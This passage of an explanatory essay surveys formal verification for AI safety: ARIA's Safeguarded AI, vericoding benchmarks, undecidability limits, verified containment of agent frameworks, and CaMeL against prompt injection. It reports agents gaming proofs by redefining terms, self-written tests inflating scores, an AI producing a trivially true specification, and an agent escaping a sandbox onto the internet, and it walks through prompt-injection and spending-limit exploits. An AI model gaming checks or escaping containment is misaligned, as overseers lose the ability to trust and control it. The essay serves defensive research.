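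Dalrymple and colleagues ask for less than Tegmark and Omohundro did in 2023, because they accept an upper limit on the probability of harm. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong guarantees. Automated red-teaming, in which a program keeps trying inputs that might make the AI misbehave, reaches level 4 if it has access only to the AI's outputs. Level 8 requires a known bound on how much the tests left uncovered. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero, and level 10 requires a proof that people can read.

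They also show how doubts about the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance of failure at each step, ε, is one in 10,000, the chance of no failure is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. Partly for this reason, one proposal is to approve an AI for a limited period and shut it down at the end unless it passes verification again.

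### The programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave Dalrymple a budget to try this out. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme began in 2024 and aimed to use frontier AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains. Dalrymple hoped that success would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

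In November 2025 the programme cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised AI systems to write the models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the strand went into software tools for modelling and proof instead.

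Nora Ammann later took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann writes in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

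AI got better at proofs sooner than supporters of the original argument planned for, but governments and companies haven't agreed to put powerful AI behind a verifier. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, protects the people who install it from an AI attacker but doesn't restrain the attacker elsewhere.

Ammann also leaves open how much help people can get from AI that isn't reliably aligned. A checker can catch a bad proof from a misaligned AI, but people will also want AI to help write the specifications and world models, and a checker can't verify that these describe what people want. As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects that what people have to trust will be mostly the specifications and assumptions.

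The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a newer attempt to design safety in from the start. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. They compare AI safety today with the early history of encryption, when people invented codes, watched others break them, and patched them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined "secure" precisely and built methods that met the definition under explicit mathematical assumptions. Some of these methods have withstood decades of attack and a huge increase in computing power.

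The comparison is encouraging because a good cryptographic definition covers every attacker with limited computing power, including those using methods nobody has thought of, and a defence against a superintelligence needs the same coverage. But it is easier to define what an encrypted message should hide than to define harm. RESI's founders seem aware of this, as they plan to look for impossibility results as well as methods, and say such a result may show that researchers need to restate the problem. The institute hasn't yet announced its working groups, so it is too early to judge it by results.

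### Vericoding

*Vericoding* is the part of the plan that researchers can already measure. A person writes a formal specification, and an AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. The name plays on "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in ordinary language and accept code that may have bugs.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications in three languages. One task concerns adding two binary numbers that the computer stores as lists of digits. The specification requires that every digit of the answer is 0 or 1, and that

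value(add(*a*, *b*)) = value(*a*) + value(*b*)

It doesn't mention carrying digits. The AI has to come up with that and then prove that its method works for numbers of any length.

On most tasks each model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. A separate program looked for cheating, such as telling the checker to assume the result. The headline figures count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it.

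| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to supply more of the steps. Bursuc and colleagues think Lean's low score is mostly because models had trained on Lean proofs about mathematics rather than about programs. The tasks were small, typically needing fewer than 100 lines of code. In a sample of successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications translated badly from another language, so the AI's proofs were valid but didn't show quite what was intended.

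The 2026 figures depend greatly on how the AI works. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks, without letting them reason at length first. The best, GPT-5.4, solved 24.6%, and ten models together solved 32.2%. On the same groups of tasks, the 2025 results work out to about 22% for the best model and 31% for all nine together, so the newer models hardly improved on them.

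AI agents that keep revising their work in response to Lean's messages do much better. On VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, *Eureka* (2026) reports that all four agent systems it compares proved at least 84.7%, against 10.6% to 19.6% for general models without such a system. Lwin gave ordinary coding agents 100 proof tasks from real software projects. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex proved between 93 and 100 of them, at a total cost of $68 to $157. These tasks were easier than vericoding because the agents had to prove existing statements, not write the programs, but the proofs were the hard part for models in 2025.

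Lwin also found that checking proofs takes a lot of care. Under a stricter audit the same agents scored only 82 to 89, since some proofs depended on earlier results that had gaps or that Lean's kernel hadn't fully checked. An agent can also cheat by changing a definition. If a theorem says that some number is the greatest in a set, the agent can redefine "greatest" to mean "in the set". The theorem reads the same as before but is now trivial to prove. Lwin's system checks for such changes before it accepts a proof. People who let an untrusted AI write proofs will need the same protection for every definition the specification uses.

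### Whether it is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that mathematical proof is the only way to secure advanced AI. The theorem guarantees that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every model of them, meaning every structure in which the axioms hold. A safety property with no proof must therefore fail in some model. They add that even the largest computers have a finite number of states, and conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated in some way, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

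The logic is sound for a finite computer that nothing outside can affect, and it doesn't need Gödel's theorem. If a complete list of the states the computer can reach contains no forbidden state, the list is a proof of safety. If it contains one, the route to that state is an attack. But even a kilobyte of memory has far too many possible states for anyone to list, so a proof may exist but be too long to write down, or an attack may exist but be too hard for even a superintelligence to find. If memory is unlimited, no general method can determine whether a forbidden state is reachable. Security also depends on how much work it takes to find a proof or an attack, which the theorem doesn't address.

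Digital signatures show why this matters. A signature is a string of bits that a forger could guess, so the claim "nobody can sign without the key" is strictly false and cannot be proved. People rely on signatures because they assume that finding the right string would take far too long, which is called a hardness assumption. Provable contracts would rely on signatures too. Tegmark and Omohundro could change the specification to require that no attacker with a given amount of computing power can forge a signature if the assumption is true. This is a sensible repair, which cryptographers also use, but it makes the guarantee depend on the assumption.

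The other half of their argument is more convincing. Even if a system without a safety proof happens to be safe, the people in charge still have to decide whether to trust it, and a superintelligent adversary could manipulate their beliefs and fake the evidence. A proof that they check themselves is much harder to fake. This is a strong reason to want proofs wherever possible, but it doesn't show that proofs are possible for the properties that matter most. It also doesn't rule out avoiding the problem by never building the adversary.

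Tegmark and Omohundro state the claim with varying strength. In one place they call proof "likely the only way to avoid existential risk", and in another they say it "may be the only guaranteed solution". The second version is easier to defend, though it is close to a tautology. In 2024 they joined Dalrymple and others in a more cautious view, writing that their framework "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees, since researchers might instead turn a neural network's decision rules into a readable form and prove properties of those rules directly. They also recommend continuing with testing and other methods.

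### Objections from a maker of testing tools

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program that tests software on random inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

One objection is that nobody can verify a neural network's weights. Even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A proof also can't treat the weights as exact real numbers for simplicity, because computers round their arithmetic and the rounding sometimes causes bugs.

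Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree, and expect that most of the powerful code people deploy won't be neural networks. They would use networks to discover algorithms, then have AI rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code that people can verify. In a 2023 talk, Tegmark gave the example of a small network that he and Ziming Liu trained to add binary numbers. A program then extracted the method the network had learned as Python code, and they proved in Dafny that the method adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Dalrymple and colleagues would instead leave the network as it is and verify each of its outputs. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, because somebody must now show that the world model is accurate.

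Hatfield-Dodds also expects verified software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If so, companies will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and people will still have to deal with the risks. Tegmark's 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, contains the best reply. He argues that neural networks are good at learning, but that ordinary code can do what they have learned just as efficiently. Cats can't write down any of their knowledge, while people can turn a modest part of theirs into code. Tegmark conjectures that this share keeps growing with intelligence, so a near-superintelligent AI could export much of what it knows as verified programs. His group is already trying to verify the messaging app Signal.

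It is only a conjecture, and adding binary numbers is a very favourable case because everybody knows what the right answer is. Nobody has a formal specification of a good translation or a correct medical diagnosis, and vericoding can't start without one, however good AI becomes at the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more persuasively that once people have good specifications and tools, each new system should be much cheaper to verify, whereas thorough testing has to start again for every model. That would help verified software compete where specifications exist, as they do for a lot of security software.

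The last objection is that a safe tool can easily become an agent. Somebody can ask the tool for the best action, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, send the commands, and repeat. Hatfield-Dodds says that the only difference between a tool and an agent is "a trivial for-loop", a few lines of code that make a program repeat a task.

Tegmark and Omohundro would answer by putting the guarantee in the robot and the chips as well as in the tool. The loop could still run, but the robot could carry out only commands that met its contract. This works if the contract also covers harmful sequences of individually harmless actions, and if people can't buy a robot without such a contract. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for global standards that every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to follow. As long as some makers don't follow them, anyone with an ordinary computer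 and robot can write the loop.

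## Whether safety can be proved at all

Some computer scientists argue that nobody could prove an advanced AI safe, however good the tools become. They rely on theorems about the limits of computation that go back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. The theorems are correct, but they rule out less than people often suppose.

### One exploit against every input

One working exploit proves that a program can be exploited, but passing a million tests doesn't prove that it has no exploit, because that claim covers every possible input and the tests cover only the inputs tried.

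Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, express this difference in the notation of logic. They write Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*) for the statement that program *P*, running on input *x*, has broken its specification within *s* steps. Anyone can check such a statement by running the program for *s* steps. The two claims are then:

*P* has an exploit: ∃*x* ∃*s* Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*)

*P* is safe: ∀*x* ∀*s* ¬Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*)

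Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "not". Logicians call the first kind of claim Σ₁ (sigma-one), meaning that at least one candidate passes a finite check. The second kind is Π₁ (pi-one), meaning that a finite check comes out the same way for every candidate. A single example is enough to prove a Σ₁ claim. Proving a Π₁ claim requires an argument that covers all the cases at once, though a single counterexample refutes it.

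"This theorem has a proof" is also Σ₁, so a mathematician looking for a proof is in the same position as an attacker looking for an exploit. In both cases an AI can propose candidates and a program can check them. When the search fails, the mathematician has wasted some computing time, but a defender who searched for exploits goes on relying on a system that may still have one. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 from an environment that OpenAI had tested.

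### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

Turing proved, in a slightly different form, that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop, or halt, on that input.

Suppose somebody had written such a program, called D. They could then write another program, G, which reads the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program would halt when run on its own text. G loops forever if D outputs yes and stops at once if D outputs no. When G is run on its own text, it therefore halts exactly when D outputs no, so D is wrong about G and no such program can exist.

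A question is *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that it is undecidable whether a program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. For example, no program can tell, for every program it is given, whether that program accepts exactly one password. *Rice's theorem* doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines.

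### Why a cleverer search doesn't help

Even an AI that has studied every known exploit cannot get round this. Suppose it proposes inputs that might break a program, a checker tries them, and the defender declares the program safe if none has worked within a set budget. An "unsafe" verdict is always correct, because the checker has seen the violation. But Kang and Kim prove that a "safe" verdict will be wrong for infinitely many programs, however well the AI chooses its inputs.

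If a method gave the wrong verdict for only finitely many programs, someone could list those programs and correct each verdict. The corrected method would then decide safety for every program, which would also solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

This also holds for a superintelligence if it is a program. Better searches are still useful, because they find more exploits with the same resources, and the infinitely many mistakes might not involve any program that people use. But failing to find an exploit never proves that none exists, even when a superintelligence does the searching.

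A cleverer AI can help much more by searching for a proof of safety. "There is a proof that *P* is safe" is a Σ₁ claim, so finding one proof settles it. The search will fail if *P* is unsafe. It will also fail for some safe programs, because no consistent axiom system that is strong enough for arithmetic and has machine-checkable proofs can prove every true Π₁ statement.

### Whether anyone can contain a superintelligence

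*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting theorem to AI. The paper describes a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary program T on an input and, if T finishes, carries out an action that harms people. HaltHarm causes harm exactly when T halts. A method that could always predict whether a program will cause harm could therefore also predict whether any program halts on a given input, which the halting theorem shows is impossible.

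The argument so far applies equally to someone judging phone apps and does not involve intelligence. To reach their conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but say that a machine restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics and poverty.

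*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that no general method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. In the same way, engineers can prove things about a particular program without a method that works for all of them. They could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Even a very capable AI would mostly have use for programs that are likely to finish and help with its task.

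The reply seems right. Curing a disease may take an enormous amount of computation, but it doesn't obviously require running every possible program with no time limit. CSER also accepts that the consequences of complex programs can be very hard to predict in practice, which is a serious but separate problem.

### A limit based on complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, looks for a limit in the amount of information a case contains. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits.

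In Hasan's paper, the string *x* records one interaction with an AI, including the input, the output and the policy that the output must follow. The theorem says that for any sound proof system, once *n* is large enough, the system can't prove any statement of the form

*x* complies with the policy, and K(*x*) > *n*

If the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large *n*, a short program could go through all the proofs, stop at the first one that establishes such a statement for a given *n*, and print its *x*. The program would need only a fixed number of bits plus about log *n* to record *n*. For large *n* this total is less than *n*, so *x* would be less complex than had been proved.

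The argument is valid, but the difficulty comes entirely from the second half of the statement, which says that the string is complex. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a proof system can't prove that a string's complexity exceeds some limit. The system may still be able to prove that the string complies. Suppose the policy requires only that the string end in a zero. Half of all strings comply, most of them are very complex, and a checker can certify every one by reading the last digit. Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every complex case that complies therefore doesn't follow from the theorem.

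### Rulebooks for a gatekeeper

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) is the most informative of these papers. In its setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether to run it. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them. Every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in a finite time.

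Pérez-Acle considers three requirements separately: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe; it must never let what it publishes depend on a secret; and it must eventually answer every request. No pair of rulebooks can classify every program correctly for any of these. The gatekeeper can confirm every violation of the first requirement by running the program until it performs the forbidden operation. For the other two, some violations can't be confirmed by any finite amount of evidence. For example, if a program has published a line when given one secret but not when given another, it may be leaking information, or the second run may just be slower.

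One of the examples is a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 up and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe to run if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. People have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but Pérez-Acle still described it as open in November 2026. A gatekeeper could understand every line of this program and still not know whether to run it.

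Any verifier that never certifies an unsafe program will also fail to certify some safe ones. One example is a program that searches for a proof of its own safety that the verifier would accept, and does something unsafe if it finds one. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and act unsafely, so the verifier would have certified an unsafe program. The proof therefore can't exist, the search never succeeds, and the program is safe. Such a program only needs to be slightly longer than the verifier's own checking code.

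Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use a similar program to compare verifiers with people. Anyone who trusts the verifier never to be wrong can prove in a few lines that the program behaves well, but the verifier can't certify it. They conclude that a verifier that is never wrong and that people trust can't match human reasoning on every program. But the human proof assumes that the verifier is never wrong. Adding that assumption to the verifier's rules creates a new verifier, and there is a new program that it can't certify.

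Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% were unsafe, excluding the few whose status was unclear. Running the programs for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle also wrote programs that get the gatekeeper's verdict and then do the opposite, and tested them on eight gatekeepers under a range of time limits. The seven gatekeepers that gave a verdict without running the program for the full time were wrong every time. A superintelligent adversary could write programs like these, so the results for random programs are not very reassuring.

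### Programs designed for verification

In reply to the halting problem, Omohundro argues that people don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. The gatekeeper can refuse the Goldbach program without finding out whether it is safe.

A small loop shows how this works. It takes a whole number N between 0 and 1,000 and adds up all the numbers from N down to 1:

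```
n = N
total = 0
while n > 0:
    total = total + n
    n = n - 1
```

Suppose the specification requires the program to halt and to keep the total at or below 500,500, so that the total always fits in the memory set aside for it.

The program halts after exactly N passes, because *n* starts at the whole number N and falls by one on each pass, and the loop ends when *n* reaches zero.

For the total, the proof uses an *invariant*, which is a statement that remains true throughout the run. Here it is that *n* never falls below zero and

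total + *n*(*n* + 1)/2 = N(N + 1)/2

Before and after each pass, the total plus *n*(*n* + 1)/2 equals N(N + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when the total is 0 and *n* is N. Each pass adds *n* to the total and reduces *n*(*n* + 1)/2 by the same amount, so the equation stays true. Since *n*(*n* + 1)/2 is never negative, the total can't exceed N(N + 1)/2. N is at most 1,000, so the total is at most 1,000 × 1,001/2 = 500,500.

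According to Kang and Kim, a safety proof usually relies on an invariant that holds at the start, is preserved by every step, and rules out a violation. The proof never has to follow a whole run, so an invariant can cover infinitely many inputs as easily as 1,001.

A small change can make the problem much harder. Suppose the loop instead halves *n* when it is even, replaces it with 3*n* + 1 when it is odd, and stops at 1. Now *n* sometimes rises, so the falling-counter argument no longer works. The Collatz conjecture, another of Pérez-Acle's examples, is that this loop stops for every positive starting number. A designer who needs a guarantee can choose a loop with a falling counter instead.

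Designers can also build larger programs from parts already proved safe, if they prove that the way they combine the parts preserves safety. Melo, Máximo and colleagues recommend this for AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always halts. An agent that runs the network in a loop may run forever, but a limit on the number of steps restores the guarantee. Halting makes questions about an AI's behaviour answerable in principle, but Melo and colleagues point out that it doesn't make the AI aligned.

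### The price of refusing some safe programs

The theorems rule out a method that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is safe. A system can still run only the programs it can prove safe, as long as people accept that it will reject some safe ones. Operating systems already do this with eBPF, a way of adding small programs to the system's core, where a verifier rejects any program it cannot prove safe.

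How many safe programs are rejected depends on how good the proofs are. Pérez-Acle tried a crude rule that admits a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A better prover would admit many of the safe programs this rule rejects, and progress in AI should help build one.

Even with a time limit, a gatekeeper that is both quick and reliable has to refuse some programs. A gatekeeper could run every program for the whole period and see what happens, but Pérez-Acle proves that one that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case. The finite memory of real computers doesn't help either, because they have far too many possible states to list.

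### When the program is a general learner

The loop is easy to verify because it does one thing and its code never changes, whereas a general learner might acquire almost any skill and might rewrite its own code as it learns.

Once training has finished, the network is at least a fixed program. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest for tools that check trained networks against formal specifications. Such checks are difficult to scale. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study a basic verification question about transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The question is undecidable for the idealised transformers theorists often study. It becomes decidable when the network does its arithmetic with a fixed number of digits, as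 real computers do, but in some cases the time needed still grows at least exponentially.

If a system keeps learning, a proof that today's version is safe may not hold for tomorrow's. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that if a method of self-modification turns at least some safe programs into unsafe ones, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next modification will change its safety status. The paper concludes that people can certify that a system will stay safe only if its behavior has stopped changing, and therefore that no general AI can be verifiably safe.

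The theorem holds, but the conclusion goes too far. Suppose a program is safe if its answer to a certain question isn't 7, and each modification adds 2 to all its answers. A program that answers 5 will become unsafe at the next modification, so the example meets the theorem's conditions. A program that answers 8 will go on to answer 10, 12, 14 and so on, and it will never answer 7 however many times it changes, because all these answers are even. As with the halting theorem, the lack of a method that works for every program doesn't prevent a proof about a particular one.

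Designers could therefore let a learner change itself only when a fixed checker accepts a proof that the new version still meets the specification. They would lose some improvements that are safe but hard to prove safe. They would also have to keep the checker and the specification out of the learner's reach. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) finds that agents that write their own tests can raise their scores while getting worse at the real task. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) notes that many existing guarantees for learning systems assume that the learner has no influence over its tasks or its evaluator. It proposes a statistical check on every self-modification, which is weaker than a proof but may be easier to obtain.

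Tegmark and Omohundro propose deploying verified code in place of the AI that learned the task, but they acknowledge a problem with timing. An AI may need to be about as intelligent as a person before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. As an alternative, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest having a second AI extract the knowledge by studying the first one's network.

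Both approaches need a specification, and nobody knows how to specify good behavior for a general learner in every situation it might meet. It is much easier to specify what the learner's surroundings must prevent it from doing, such as writing to a certain part of memory or sending a message without a key. A proof that these limits hold can remain valid while the learner changes, because it is about the code that enforces them.

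## Guarantees that hold whatever the AI decides to do

Suppose an AI can affect the world only by sending requests to a small program, and the program carries out a request only if it meets a fixed rule. A proof that the program enforces the rule holds for any AI connected to it, however intelligent, because the proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its requests. This prevents a harm only if people can write a rule that blocks every request that would cause it, and if the AI has no other way to act.

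In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) turn this idea into a theorem and try it on a working program. They verify *agentic frameworks*, the software that turns a language model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. Existing verification tools can handle a framework because it is conventional code, unlike the model's weights.

### The AI as a source of arbitrary actions

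The framework accepts only actions of a declared *type*, which lists the forms an action may take, such as "read the file at this path", and the kinds of values each form takes. Moon and Varshney represent the AI in Dafny as a procedure with no body that returns some action of this type. Nothing specifies which action it will be, so Dafny accepts a proof only if it holds for every action of the type. People who build verification tools call this use of an arbitrary value *havoc*.

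The proof therefore holds whether a superintelligence chooses the sequence of actions or a random number generator produces it. It needs no assumption about the AI's training or goals. Moon and Varshney compare the approach to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when operators lose control, whatever caused the problem.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The proof uses two descriptions of the layer that carries out actions. The abstract model is a simple account of what the layer may do, and the concrete model follows the steps of the code. A *refinement proof* links them by showing that:

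- the two models start in matching states;
- whenever the concrete model takes a step in response to an action, the abstract model can take a step for the same action, with a matching effect, that leaves the two in matching states again;
- if the abstract step obeys the abstract safety rule, the concrete step obeys the concrete one.

A safety rule has the form Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′), where *s* is the state before the step, *a* the AI's action, *e* the effect and *s*′ the state afterwards. A refused action counts as a step with no effect. The soundness theorem is then:

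*If every step of the abstract model obeys its rule for every sequence of actions, and the concrete model refines the abstract one, then every step of the concrete model obeys its rule, whatever chooses the actions.*

To prove it, take any run of the concrete model. The two models start in matching states, so the refinement proof supplies an abstract step for the first action. That step leaves the models in matching states, so the same argument applies to each later action. This gives an abstract run with the same actions. Every step of it obeys the abstract rule, and the refinement proof carries this over to the concrete run.

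So far the theorem applies only to a model. To apply it to the world, Moon and Varshney assume *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every outside effect available to the AI passes through the verified layer and is represented in the model. If the AI's process can also open a network connection directly, the AI can send out whatever it likes even though the theorem is still true. The agent that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 found a way onto the internet. Proofs about the framework can't rule out such a route, so Moon and Varshney recommend also running the verified layer inside a sandbox. The theorem doesn't cover faults in the underlying operating system and hardware either.

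The rest of the trusted base is fairly small. It includes the safety rule, the definitions of which states and effects match, the code that turns the model's text into typed actions, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. The AI, its prompts and its training are not part of it.

### What Moon and Varshney verified

They chose PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines, and gave it four kinds of action. They proved that the agent reads files only inside a specified folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and never exceeds a maximum number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds and compiled the verified code to Python. When they fed the compiled program both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones.

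AI models wrote the specifications and proofs. An AI that can see the code may write a specification that just describes what the code already does, so Moon and Varshney hid the code from the AI while it wrote the safety property. They also required two deliberately damaged versions of each proof to fail.

For comparison, they repeated the process without hiding the code, and one result is worrying. The agent was allowed to read only documents on an approved list, but the specification template had places only for files and tools. The AI that had seen the code left the tool-call record empty, so the rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was trivially true and did not restrict the documents. The proof was valid, so Dafny accepted it, and it passed every quality check, though a person reading the specification might have noticed the problem. The AI that had not seen the code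 recorded documents as if they were tool calls, so the rule did restrict them.

The demonstration is also small, and Moon and Varshney want to extend it to larger frameworks with dozens of action types. They point out that the guarantee weakens as the list of actions gets broader. If one approved tool runs any command the AI gives it, the proof shows little more than that the AI used an approved tool.

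### A spending limit

A toy example shows how much such a proof covers. An agent may spend at most 100 a day. The state is a single number, *s*, which is the total the layer has recorded since midnight. The agent can request a payment of any non-negative amount *a*, and the layer handles one request at a time:

```
if s + a <= 100:
    send a
    s = s + a
else:
    do nothing
```

At midnight a clock that the agent can't touch sets *s* back to 0.

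Let *m* be the money that has actually left the account since midnight. The rule is that *m* never exceeds 100. The invariant is

*s* = *m* and *m* ≤ 100

At midnight both numbers are 0, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds before some request. If *s* + *a* is more than 100, the layer does nothing and neither number changes. Otherwise the layer sends *a* and both numbers rise to *s* + *a*, so they remain equal and at most 100. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of requests. An agent that splits a payment of 1,000 into a hundred payments of 10 will get only the first ten through.

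The amount has to be non-negative. If the layer accepted negative amounts and the bank ignored them, the agent could request a payment of −900. Since 0 − 900 is less than 100, the layer would accept the request and record *s* = −900, although no money had moved. A request for 1,000 would then bring the recorded total to 100, and the layer would send the 1,000.

The proof above would reveal this mistake, because a negative payment changes *s* but not *m*, so the two are no longer equal. But a designer who had tried to prove only that *s* ≤ 100 would have succeeded, even though the recorded total no longer measured what the designer cared about.

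Handling one request at a time matters too. If the layer checked two requests for 40 at once, with 60 already spent, it could approve both and bring total spending to 140. Moon and Varshney's model likewise leaves out simultaneous actions.

Even if the proof is correct, the agent can do a lot without breaking the rule. It can spend 100 just before midnight and another 100 just after. It can also send 100 to a thief every day, or 36,500 a year, because the rule doesn't restrict who gets the money. The designer could add a list of approved payees with little change to the proof, but the agent could still pay an approved supplier for goods that nobody ordered. To prevent that, the layer would need a record of genuine orders that the agent can't write to, and somebody would have to keep that record accurate.

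### Checking each action with a solver

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* describes a system with a similar limit, of 500. The AI has to submit each action in a fixed format. Ordinary code, with no AI in it, translates the action into logic, and an automatic solver checks whether the action is consistent with the current state and all the safety rules. The system blocks any action that isn't. The AI doesn't supply a proof, as it would with proof-carrying code, so it can't submit a proof about one action and then perform another.

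The argument for safety is again an induction over steps. It works because the state and the action together determine what happens next. If they allowed more than one outcome, "consistent with the rules" would mean only that a safe outcome was possible. The proof for the transfer limit also relies on total spending never falling, which is true only if no transfer is negative, and its transfer rule doesn't include this condition.

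In the transfer experiment, the solver made the right decision every time for all five AI models that produced usable results. A conventional access check that looked at each transfer separately scored 50% for four of the five, because it couldn't detect small transfers adding up. Language models acting as judges scored from 43% to 100%. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 15 seconds for a judge. The experiment used a few scenarios designed to illustrate the method, so the proof is better evidence than the scores.

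Besides side channels, the guarantee excludes physical tampering with the trusted base. It assumes that carrying out an action has only the effects its formal description mentions. It also doesn't cover rules that nobody thought to write. The paper states that the system proves the agent broke none of the stated rules, not that it did nothing unsafe. The method suits a short list of things that must never happen better than open-ended work.

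### Agents that read untrusted text

Sometimes the attacker is a person rather than the model. In a *prompt injection*, somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads it follows them as if they came from its user. Developers can train models to resist this, but training gives no guarantee. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a design that separates the agent's plan from the data it reads.

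Suppose a user asks an agent to find meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague. A quarantined model with no access to tools reads the notes and writes the summary. An interpreter runs the program without showing the planner the notes or the summary. Instructions hidden in the notes may therefore corrupt the summary, but they can't add a step to the program.

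They could still affect the data the program uses. The interpreter therefore labels each value with its source and who may see it, and anything computed from that value inherits the labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. This is *information-flow control*, an idea from the 1970s.

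CaMeL blocks attacks very well but can make an agent much less useful. Most tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, and attacks hidden in the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL at first completed 67% of the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a later run by other researchers in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%). Those researchers had to adapt the software to fit their tests, which may explain some of the difference. Their own system completed 59 tasks (61%) but didn't block every attack.

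Part of the loss arises because the planner must write the whole program before seeing the data, so it can't add a step when a result turns out to need one. The loss is smaller with stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks and found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest.

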